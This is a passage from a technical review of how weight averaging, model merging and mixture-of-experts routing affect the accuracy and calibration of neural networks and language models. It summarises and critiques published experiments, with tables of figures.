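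Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both started from the same weights. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same random weights but showed them the ImageNet photographs in different orders. The averaged network did no better than guessing. If the two networks had also shared the early part of their training, averaging did not reduce accuracy. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a failure outside image classification. Averaging the weights of ensemble members produced a network that did worse than a single member, and the gap was wider in log loss than in accuracy.

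### Uniform and greedy soups

Wortsman and colleagues' simplest recipe, the uniform soup, averages every fine-tuned network. The greedy soup is more selective:

1. Rank the networks by accuracy on held-out data, and start with the best one.
2. Add the next network to the average.
3. Keep it if held-out accuracy does not fall, and otherwise remove it.
4. Repeat until every network has had a turn.

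The greedy soup can't be less accurate than the best single network on the held-out data, although it can be on new data.

The main experiment used CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet with different training settings. The greedy recipe kept five of these networks. The ensembles in the table average logits. The last column is the mean over five test sets of images, such as sketches, that differ from the training photographs.

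| Predictor | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The greedy soup was nearly as accurate as the ensembles on ImageNet and more accurate than the greedy ensemble on shifted data, although it runs only one network. With a much larger image model, a greedy soup of 14 networks reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, and the greedy ensemble reached 90.93%.

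Uniform soups are riskier than greedy soups. In tests on text classification, uniform soups did worse than the best single network in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. With BERT-large on a two-class sentiment task, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 50.8%, close to guessing. The settings varied widely, so some of the networks were probably too far apart to average. Greedy soups beat the best single network in 10 of the 20 cases and matched it in the other 10. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes soups of fine-tuned networks as often competitive with ensembles, but adds that ensembles of networks trained from scratch gain more.

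### Twenty networks that differ only in random seed

Training settings can affect calibration, so Wortsman and colleagues compared a uniform soup with an ensemble using 20 CLIP networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds. Both the soup and the ensemble were more accurate than the individual networks. The ensemble was also better calibrated than they were, but the soup was not.

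The soup's ECE did not improve. If the CLIP networks were overconfident, as fine-tuned classifiers often are, the soup's extra accuracy should have reduced its ECE, so its confidence probably rose by about as much as its accuracy. Unlike a linear pool, a soup can be more confident than its members are on average.

This was one experiment with one pretrained model and one dataset, so it doesn't show that soups never improve calibration. Poor calibration might also be easy to correct, since a developer can fit a temperature to a soup as to any other network. Wortsman and colleagues' third recipe, the learned soup, fits a temperature together with the members' weights in the average to minimise log loss on held-out data.

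### The loss gap between a soup and an ensemble

A soup can match an ensemble's accuracy because averaging weights is often close to averaging logits, which gives the logarithmic pool. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the remaining gap in log loss between a soup of two networks and an ensemble of their logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{Var}_{Y\sim p_{\text{soup}}}\left[\Delta f_Y(x)\right]\right).$$

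A negative result means the soup has the lower loss. The factor in front depends only on the mix. It is zero when one network has all the weight and largest, at 1/8, when the two have equal weight.

The first term in the brackets is minus the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two networks. If the loss forms a valley with its lowest point between them, the curvature is positive and this term favours the soup.

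The second term is never negative, so it can only raise the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's. For each answer $Y$, $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two networks' logits on input $x$. The variance weights these differences by the soup's probabilities. With two possible answers, the variance equals $p(1-p)D^2$, where $p$ is the soup's confidence and $D$ is the difference between the networks' log-odds. Suppose $D$ is 2, the networks have equal weight and $\beta$ is 1. The term then adds 0.12 to the soup's relative loss if its confidence is 0.60, but only 0.005 if its confidence is 0.99. This term therefore adds little to the gap when the networks have similar logits or when the soup is very confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

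If the logits change exactly linearly between the two networks, the soup and the ensemble are the same predictor, and the two terms cancel. Otherwise, any remaining difference comes from the logits changing nonlinearly between the networks.

In tests on 21 pairs of networks, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the true gaps in both loss and error rate, as long as Wortsman and colleagues left out networks fine-tuned with a high learning rate. But the formula explains little about calibration. The factor $\beta$ multiplies all the logits, so it acts as one divided by a temperature, and Wortsman and colleagues set it separately for each soup to minimise log loss. This removes much of the soup's overall overconfidence or underconfidence before the comparison starts. They did this because they wanted to predict differences in error rate, and fixing $\beta$ at 1 made those predictions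 much worse. Even with $\beta$ at 1, log loss reflects both accuracy and calibration, so two predictors with the same loss can have different ECEs. The formula therefore helps to explain why the 20-network soup was accurate, but not why its calibration failed to improve.

### What instruction tuning does to calibration

Developers of language models first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions, often also using reinforcement learning from human ratings. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured calibration before and after this tuning in open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options.

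| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Tuned: accuracy | Tuned: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 0.024 | 29.8% | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 0.024 | 39.8% | 0.533 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 0.037 | 47.8% | 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 0.063 | 43.1% | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 0.059 | 37.7% | 0.191 |

Accuracy rose or fell by at most five points, so most of the increase in ECE came from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

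*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a smaller effect in six other comparisons of base and tuned models. Tuning raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. Putting the questions in the chat format that users normally see added another 2.7 points of ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute part of the increase in ECE to this format, because tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. They also blame benchmarks that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

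Tuning may not erase what the base model learned about its own reliability. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in base models' internal activations that tracks confidence. In all three model families tested, adding or subtracting that direction in the tuned models' activations changed the confidence they stated. The experiment measured written confidence rather than token probabilities, but it suggests that some of the information survives tuning in a form that the tuned model uses badly.

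### Mixing a tuned model with its base

Hu and colleagues averaged each tuned model with its own base model, giving the tuned model a share $\lambda$ of the weights:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

The main results use a version that moves along an arc instead of a straight line, but the two versions usually gave similar accuracy and ECE. Neither requires training. In the table for Gemma-3-12B, the fourth column is the score on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a minimum length. The last column is a safety score from ToxiGen, a test built around hateful text, where higher is safer.

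| Tuned model's share | MMLU-Pro accuracy | ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An equal mix of the two models' weights was more accurate than either parent and had half the tuned model's expected calibration error (ECE). If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE, which is about 0.93 for the tuned model and 0.71 for the mix. Confidence then fell by about 22 points while accuracy rose by four. The mix was still overconfident by about 27 points, so its confidence would need further correction before anyone could rely on it.

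Llama-3.1-8B showed a larger improvement on GPQA:

| Tuned model's share | GPQA accuracy | ECE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 31.5% | 0.058 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 31.1% | 0.075 | 23.7% |
| 0.7 | 33.0% | 0.065 | 28.8% |
| 0.9 | 32.4% | 0.080 | 39.2% |
| 1 (tuned) | 29.1% | 0.320 | 73.0% |

At a share of 0.7, ECE was almost as low as in the base model, and accuracy was 3.9 points higher than in the tuned model. Accuracy was only 1.5 points higher than in the base model, and that difference may be due to chance because 0.7 was the best of nine mixes on the same questions. The mix also lost most of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions, scoring 28.8% on IFEval instead of 73.0%.

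Most of the change happened between tuned-model shares of 0.9 and 1. Averaging in a one-tenth share of the base weights cut ECE by three quarters and the IFEval score by almost half. This sudden change is surprising because the scores moved smoothly across the other mixes. A difference in prompt format between the released model and the mixes could produce the same pattern. The IFEval scores of some Qwen2.5-7B mixes also vary erratically, from 43% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.4 and 50% at 0.5, which again suggests that something besides the weights may have varied. The Gemma results on MMLU-Pro, where ECE rises steadily with the tuned model's share, are better evidence for the effect of mixing.

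Mixing in the base model also reduces safety. Gemma's ToxiGen score fell from 86.4 to 58.2 when the base model's share was a tenth, and to 43.3, about the base model's level, in an equal mix. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.8 to 58.1 at a tenth. All nine Qwen mixes scored slightly below the base model's 60.3 on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma mixes scored slightly higher than either parent on a test of hazardous knowledge. These results don't quite support Hu and colleagues' argument that no mix is less safe than the base model, which is already public. The differences are under three points, but the loss relative to the tuned model, which a developer would otherwise deploy, is large.

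A developer who wants only better confidence can leave the tuned weights unchanged and use temperature scaling, though Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy. Two 2026 methods avoid the need for labels by using the base model as a reference. *SupportCal* (2026) fits a temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closer to the base model's, and gives graded weights to questions on which the two disagree. *BaseCal* (2026) recovers better confidence from the tuned model's internal activations. Both methods assume that the base model is well calibrated on the task.

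### Does the base model's calibration explain the improvement?

One explanation for the conflicting results is that the 20 CLIP networks were all overconfident, so averaging their weights could not correct the problem, whereas a base language model is well calibrated and can offset the tuned model's overconfidence. If so, averaging the two should improve calibration when the base model is better calibrated than the tuned one, and worsen it when the base model is less well calibrated.

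Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) provide data for such a test in *EPICAR*. They mixed six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models with versions tuned on mathematics problems. One kind of tuning, STaR, repeatedly trains a model on its own correct solutions. Their own method, EpiCaR, also trains it to judge whether its solutions are right. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked if its answer is correct. The table shows six of the twelve mixes.

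| Model and tuning | Base ECE | Tuned ECE | Mixed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B, EpiCaR | 0.101 | 0.297 | 0.161 |
| Qwen-3-4B, STaR | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.240 |
| Qwen-3-4B, EpiCaR | 0.093 | 0.137 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3-8B, STaR | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.492 |
| Qwen-3-8B, STaR | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.190 |
| Llama-3-3B, EpiCaR | 0.376 | 0.108 | 0.167 |

The last row is the most informative, because the tuned model was much better calibrated than its base and the mix was worse calibrated than the tuned model. In the Llama-3-8B row, both parents and the mix had an ECE of about 0.49. Nine of the twelve mixes had an ECE between those of their parents or equal to one of them. The mix in the third row is a clear exception, with a worse ECE than either parent. Yeom and colleagues report the best share they found for each mix, which biases the results in favour of mixing.

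These results support the part of the explanation that concerns the base model. Moving weights towards a model usually moves calibration towards that model's, whether that improves or worsens it. The results also weaken the case for using mixing instead of temperature scaling. For Qwen-3-4B with STaR, mixing lowered ECE from 0.273 to 0.240, but fitting a temperature to the unmixed tuned model lowered it to 0.154. Fitting a temperature to the mixed model gave 0.168, which is worse than fitting one to the unmixed model.

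The part about shared overconfidence is less convincing. The 20 CLIP networks probably were similarly overconfident, because they had the same settings and training data, but ensembling them still improved calibration. Disagreement between members lowers an ensemble's confidence, as Rahaman and Thiery found for averaged probabilities. Averaging weights may cancel some of the random differences between networks without lowering confidence in the same way. Comparing the soup's logits with the members' mean logits on the same images would test this.

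The two experiments also differ in model type, number of members and size of the initial error. A cleaner comparison would be to tune one well-calibrated base model several times, then measure both a soup of the tuned copies and a mix of one copy with the base. Other work on merging helps little because it mostly measures accuracy and sometimes uses "calibration" in another sense. In *Error-Subspace Calibration for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026), for example, "post-merging calibration" means bringing a merged model closer to the specialist models it came from, to recover lost performance. For language models, the paper reports task scores and no measures of confidence.

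### Overconfident sources merge best

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) found in *DisTaC* that calibrating each model before merging can badly damage accuracy when the models have learned different tasks. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite scenes, and combined the eight networks into one. Most of the merging methods they tested add up the changes that fine-tuning made to the pretrained weights.

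To vary confidence, they used label smoothing, which trains a network towards a target somewhat below 1 for the right answer. The individual networks were about 90% accurate with or without it, but the accuracy of the merged networks depended on it. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks for four merging methods.

| Merging method | Ordinary sources | Smoothed sources | Smoothed sources after DisTaC |
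|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| TIES | 74.0% | 54.5% | 68.7% |
| TSVM | 83.3% | 60.7% | 81.5% |
| Iso-CTS | 81.0% | 72.5% | 69.0% |

The ordinary networks were strongly overconfident. A small amount of smoothing made them well calibrated, and a larger amount made them underconfident. Accuracy after merging fell with each increase in smoothing. A plausible reason is that the changes learned for other tasks disturb the logits, and this is less likely to change the top prediction when the gap between the top two logits is large.

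DisTaC raises a network's confidence before merging. It trains a copy of the network on unlabelled images so that the copy's probabilities at a temperature of 10 match the original's at a temperature of 1. An exact match would require logits ten times as large, so at the normal temperature of 1 the copy is much more confident than the original, while its accuracy stays about the same. DisTaC recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the four methods in the table, which suggests that low confidence itself caused much of the damage. It reduced accuracy with Iso-CTS, though it helped that method too on a larger version of CLIP.

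Yoshida and colleagues recommend merging overconfident networks first and then calibrating the result, for instance by temperature scaling. This order keeps the accuracy that overconfident networks provide, and it also worked best for output ensembles. A merged network that covers eight tasks may still need a separate temperature for each task if it is overconfident on some and underconfident on others.

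## Experiments on routing in mixture-of-experts models

Merging produces one network that applies the same weights to every input. A mixture of experts is also one network, but its router chooses which weights to use for each token. This design is now standard for large open models. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, found that all 18 openly available models in the top 50 on the LMArena leaderboard were mixtures of experts.

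### One layer, step by step

Each block of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token's activation vector $h$ separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with $N$ smaller ones, the experts, and a router that holds one learned vector $w_i$ per expert. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis, describes how the layer handles a token:

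1. The router takes the dot product of $h$ with each expert's vector. This gives one router logit per expert, $\ell_i = w_i \cdot h$.
2. A softmax turns the router logits into router probabilities, $s_i = e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$.
3. The router keeps the $K$ experts with the highest probabilities, the set $S(h)$, and drops the rest.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1: $g_i = s_i / \sum_{j \in S(h)} s_j$.
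5. Only the chosen experts run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum $\sum_{i \in S(h)} g_i\,E_i(h)$.

Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two per token, and computes router logits of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The router probabilities are 0.532, 0.323, 0.119 and 0.026. The layer runs only the first two experts and rescales their probabilities to weights of 0.622 and 0.378, though some designs skip this rescaling (step 4). The transformer then adds the weighted sum of the experts' outputs to its running activations and passes them to the next block. Li and Wicker tested IBM's Granite, which has about 3 billion parameters and 32 such layers. Each layer has 40 experts and runs eight per token.

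### Averaging activations is not averaging probabilities

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991 in a form that does average probabilities. Each expert has its own distribution over the answers, and a gate weights these distributions differently for each input $x$:

$$p(k \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, p_i(k \mid x).$$

A mixture that averages its experts' probabilities is a linear pool whose weights change with the input, so its confidence can't exceed the weighted mean of the experts' confidences. If two experts predict yes with probabilities 0.99 and 0.60, and the gate gives them weights of 0.622 and 0.378, the mixture's confidence is 0.843. The Ranjan-Gneiting theorem concerns fixed weights, so it doesn't rule out a calibrated mixture here. If the gate gives all the weight to one expert for each input, the mixture returns that expert's probabilities, and it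 is calibrated if each expert is calibrated on the inputs it receives.

A transformer's experts output activations instead of probabilities. If only a linear map came between the expert layer and the logits, the layer's weighted sum would be equivalent to a weighted average of logits. The model would then be a logarithmic pool, and in the example its confidence would be 0.953. In a real transformer, normalisation and usually many more layers come between the sum and the final softmax, so the results proved for the two pools do not apply.

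The router's probabilities also do not measure confidence in the answer. A router probability of 0.95 is one expert's score in one layer. If the router splits its weight equally between two experts that produce the same vector, the split does not change the output, and the model can still give its answer a probability of 0.99. The router can also give 0.95 to an expert whose output leaves two answers equally likely. Router probabilities might still correlate with errors, but only experiments can show whether they do.

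### Matched dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its weights on every token. Training a dense model and a mixture of experts in the same way would test how routing affects calibration, but such comparisons tend to focus on accuracy or log loss. Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, found that at modest training budgets mixtures matched dense language models with about a quarter of the computation. The advantage varied so much between tasks that they suspected the two designs generalise differently. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) matched models by the number of parameters active per token, and the mixtures had perplexities more than 2 points lower. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a lower value could come from better calibration,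 sharper predictions or both. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), classifiers of matched capacity reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with experts and 87.9% without.

Calibration figures for matched pairs of mixture and dense models seem to be scarce. For images, the main source is *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021), which compared vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, with versions that had expert layers near the end. Both kinds were pretrained on the same data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. In one medium-sized pair, the mixture had a lower error rate (16.8% against 18.7%) and log loss (0.638 against 0.688) but a higher ECE (0.033 against 0.022). It also used about a fifth more computation. The dense models had better ECE consistently across sizes, while the mixtures were better at detecting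 unfamiliar images at every size but one. Allingham and colleagues suggest that the mixtures' uncertainty estimates are better ranked but wrongly scaled. If so, temperature scaling should remove much of the problem.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 language models on MMLU-Pro and identified one pair as a relatively fair comparison between mixture-of-experts and dense models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that has about 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, while Qwen3-32B is dense. The table also includes two smaller dense models from the same series. The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, including its explanation. The agreement score is the share of ten further samples that give the same answer.

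| Model | Accuracy | ECE: written number | ECE: token score | ECE: agreement | AUROC: token score | AUROC: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, dense | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.418 | 0.258 | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-14B, dense | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.292 | 0.178 | 0.700 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mixture | 66.2% | 0.264 | 0.269 | 0.155 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3-32B, dense | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.688 | 0.817 |

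Tao and colleagues conclude that the mixture is better calibrated than the dense Qwen3-32B, based on how strongly each model hedges in words. Their appendix contradicts this, because Qwen3-32B has the lower ECE on all five measures they used, including hedging (0.218 against 0.243). The mixture was better at separating right answers from wrong ones with scores from a single response, but not with scores from repeated sampling.

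The answer also depends on which dense model the mixture is compared with. The 4-billion-parameter dense model, which uses about as much computation per token as the mixture, was much less accurate and much worse calibrated. The mixture fell between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter dense models on accuracy and on every ECE measure. Calibration in this series therefore seems to follow general ability, with no clear sign that routing helps or harms it. A single pair of models couldn't show whether routing affects calibration, since even a small difference in post-training could shift calibration by more than the gap between them.

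### Ensembles inside a mixture of experts

Allingham and colleagues mainly wanted to combine the two kinds of averaging. They first built ordinary ensembles of separately fine-tuned mixtures. Ensembling improved log loss and calibration about as much for these mixtures as for dense models, so routing among experts had not already provided the benefit of averaging predictions. An ensemble of four of their largest mixtures reached 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet.

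Because such ensembles need a lot of computation, the team designed a version called E³ that needs less. It divides a layer's 32 experts into two groups of 16, each with its own router. When an image reaches the first expert layer, the network makes two copies of its activations and sends one to each group. Both copies use the same weights in all other layers. The network then makes one prediction from each copy and averages the probabilities.

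With the same number of expert runs per patch, the design allows a direct comparison between combining experts only inside the layer and also averaging two predictions at the end:

| Model | Expert runs per patch | Error | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 2 | 16.76% | 0.638 | 0.033 |
| E³ | 2 (one per group) | 16.70% | 0.622 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary mixture | 4 | 16.70% | 0.636 | 0.034 |
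| E³ | 4 (two per group) | 16.49% | 0.612 | 0.013 |
| Ordinary mixture | 8 | 16.72% | 0.635 | 0.028 |
| E³ | 8 (four per group) | 16.45% | 0.611 | 0.014 |

Running more experts in the ordinary mixture barely changed its log loss and reduced its ECE only when eight were run. Averaging two predictions roughly halved the ECE at every number of expert runs, but with four runs it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. If the ordinary mixture's calibration error was mostly overconfidence, nearly all of the improvement in ECE must have come from lower confidence, which is expected when the members of a linear pool disagree.

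Further tests support that explanation. When both copies could use all 32 experts, their predictions were almost identical and the ECE was 0.028. When the two groups shared eight experts, it was 0.021, and when they shared none, it was 0.013. Dividing the experts without copying the activations left the ECE at 0.034. E³ matched the performance of full ensembles with 30 to 45% less computation, but its detection of unfamiliar images was inconsistent, and at small sizes it was worse than an ordinary mixture.

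### Noise and the choice of experts

Top-$K$ selection has a sharp cutoff. Suppose a layer that uses two experts per token computes router logits of 2.00, 1.00 and 0.99 for its top three experts. The second expert gets a weight of 0.27 and the third gets nothing. Raising the third logit by 0.02 swaps these two experts, which can change the layer's output abruptly.

Li and Wicker measured how often such swaps happen. They fine-tuned Granite on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and added random noise to the activations before one layer at a time. They then compared the experts chosen with and without noise using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity was 0.946 at the lowest noise level in their main comparison (0.001), 0.650 at 0.005 and 0.422 at 0.010. With eight experts per token, these figures correspond to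 about 7.8, 6.3 and 4.7 experts in common.

The paper calls this noise minute, but it is larger than it sounds, because the noise level is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, as a fraction of the whole vector's average length. Granite's vectors have 1,536 coordinates, so the relative length of the whole noise vector is about 39 times the noise level. At a level of 0.001 the noise vector is about 4% as long as an average activation vector, and at 0.010 about 39%. Routing was therefore quite stable under small disturbances and unstable under large ones. The experiment also counted changes of expert rather than changes in the model's answer, and two experts with similar functions could replace each other harmlessly.

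### Two ways to make routing probabilistic

Li and Wicker's remedy is to treat the router's output as uncertain. In an earlier thesis, Li tested six probabilistic routers, including an ensemble of routers, on one 3-billion-parameter model and reported better stability and calibration. In their 2026 paper, Li and Wicker develop two approaches and test them on three models. Both approaches are variational, meaning they approximate an intractable Bayesian calculation by fitting a simpler distribution.

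The first approach adds noise to the router logits. For each token, a small extra network predicts a shift $\Delta(h)$ and a matrix $L(h)$ that sets the size of the noise and its correlation between experts. Correlation matters because experts with similar specialities tend to suit the same tokens. The layer draws $R = 35$ sets of logits and averages the resulting router probabilities:

$$\ell^{(r)} = \ell + \Delta(h) + L(h)\,\varepsilon^{(r)}, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \text{softmax}\left(\ell^{(r)}\right),$$

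where each $\varepsilon^{(r)}$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. It then picks the top $K$ experts from $\bar{s}$. Training minimises log loss plus a multiple of the penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \text{tr}(LL^\top) - \ln\det(LL^\top) - N\right).$$

The penalty is zero when the shift is zero and every logit has independent noise with a variance of 1. It grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, which keeps training from restoring the old router.

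The average $\bar{s}$ is a linear pool of router distributions, so it tends to even out the weights on the experts. The model runs only one set of $K$ experts and makes a single prediction, so there are no answers to average. The limit on a linear pool's confidence therefore can't explain any improvement in the calibration of the answers.

The second approach learns a temperature for each token. A small network predicts $T(h)$, the router divides its logits by it, and the layer samples $K$ experts from the resulting probabilities. At a low temperature, this is almost the same as choosing the top $K$. The method needs no repeated draws, but training can fail without careful initialisation. Both approaches add about 1% to the model's computation.

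### Calibration before and after

The three models were Granite, Qwen1.5-MoE (14.3 billion parameters, 2.7 billion active) and DeepSeek-MoE (16.4 billion, 2.8 billion active). Li and Wicker fine-tuned each on multiple-choice questions with its ordinary router. They then trained new routing networks in the ten layers where routing was most sensitive to noise, keeping the rest of each model frozen. The table gives ECE with the ordinary router and with the first approach.

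| Test | Granite | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.252 → 0.015 | 0.127 → 0.014 | 0.168 → 0.054 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.201 → 0.012 | 0.252 → 0.022 | 0.237 → 0.146 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.223 → 0.013 | 0.274 → 0.023 | 0.279 → 0.016 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 0.183 → 0.022 | 0.190 → 0.030 | 0.212 → 0.038 |

The largest reduction in calibration error, the paper's headline figure of 94%, comes from the first entry. The smallest was 38%, for DeepSeek on ARC-Challenge. The second approach did nearly as well on OpenBookQA, with ECEs of 0.052, 0.022 and 0.060. Accuracy changed little on the first three tests, but on MedMCQA it fell from 55.0% to 49.4% for Granite and from 54.2% to 49.0% for Qwen.

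Granite was unusually badly calibrated to begin with. It answered 74.6% of the OpenBookQA questions correctly, so if its ECE of 0.252 was all overconfidence, its average confidence was 99.8%. Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for overconfidence, but Li and Wicker did not report results for it. Their "Temp-Scale" baseline changes the temperature of the router, not that of the answer's logits, so it is unclear how much probabilistic routing adds to ordinary temperature scaling. Random dropout in the router alone, a cruder source of randomness, also lowered Granite's ECE to 0.037.

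The placement of the new routers strongly affected calibration. The same method reduced Granite's ECE only to 0.242 when applied to the first ten layers, and to 0.104 when applied to the last ten. This suggests that the extra training alone did not produce the improvement, although changes to early layers may have less influence on the final probabilities.

Each test had only 500 questions, so chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.01 to 0.04, depending on how its confidence was spread. Differences between the smallest entries mean little. Some of the starting values are also hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary routers are overconfident. Granite was 88.2% accurate on ARC-Challenge, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.118 of its ECE of 0.201. Either it was also underconfident on many questions or the figures contain an error. The paper's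 table has at least one error, since it lists a largest gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.462, and no such gap can exceed 1.

All these results come from fine-tuned models that answered with a single letter. Li and Wicker leave longer answers and models above 70 billion parameters to future work.

### Router uncertainty as a warning sign

Even if router probabilities are not confidence, they might reveal that an input is unfamiliar. Li and Wicker fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA alone and tested whether signals from the router could tell its questions from those of other exams. The AUROC here is the chance that an unfamiliar question gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, and 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for Granite:

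| Score | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the ordinary router | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Predicted variance of the router logits | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 |
| Router entropy with learned temperature | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 |
| Learned temperature alone | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.523 |

Both approaches helped most with medicine and law, whose vocabulary is very different from that of elementary science, and hardly at all with easy science questions. The comparison leaves out the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which can be computed without changing the router. It also tests how well the approaches detect unfamiliar topics, not wrong answers, and a model can be right about an unfamiliar topic or wrong about a familiar one.

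Router uncertainty can also determine how many experts to run. In *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026) add experts in order of router probability, highest first, until the probabilities sum to at least a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the token in the first example would get two experts (0.532 + 0.323 = 0.855), while one with router probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 would get all four. If the chosen experts' outputs differ widely, the method runs up to two more. The experts in this study are small adapters attached to a frozen language model, not full feed-forward networks.

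With the same average number of experts, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on eight commonsense tests was 86.5% under the rule and 86.0% under the best fixed-number method. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 0.640 to 0.668 when the score combined router entropy with the experts' disagreement. Calibration got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 0.175 to 0.186. Saliencro and colleagues also found that the router's top probability tended to be higher when the model was right, so it carries some information about errors.

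Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, used the 1991 form, in which a gate averages whole models' probabilities. The models labeled every pixel of a traffic scene. One expert was trained on city streets and the other on highways, and the gate learned to weight them. The entropy of the gate's weights was almost the same for familiar scenes as for a separate set of ambiguous ones, so it was not useful for detecting ambiguity.

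The variance between the experts' predictions was more informative. On artificially corrupted images, it was the best of the mixture's uncertainty scores at flagging wrong labels. It was poorly calibrated, unsurprisingly, since a variance of probabilities is not the probability of an error. The entropy of the combined prediction was better calibrated. With entropy as the score, the mixtures beat a plain average of the two experts on most calibration metrics for the ambiguous scenes, but the plain average often did better on corrupted images.

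The experts' different training seems to have mattered. In a second experiment, on the Cityscapes dataset, Pavlitska and colleagues trained two, five or ten experts on the same images from different starting weights, which left few differences between the experts for the gate to use. The gated mixtures had an ECE of 0.019 to 0.020, compared with 0.017 to 0.018 for simple averages of the same number of networks.

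## Studies of shared errors in panels of language models

A panel is a group of language models that all answer the same question. Agreement across a panel is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the members often make the same mistakes. People tend to treat it as strong evidence because the members often come from different developers, so they might seem more independent than networks that differ only in their random seed.

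### Four ways to pool answers

One method averages the members' probabilities for the next token, picks a token from the average, and repeats until the answer is complete. It needs every model's token probabilities and a way to match different vocabularies. The resulting confidence applies to individual tokens, so a panel can assign a high probability to every token in a long solution that rests on a wrong assumption.

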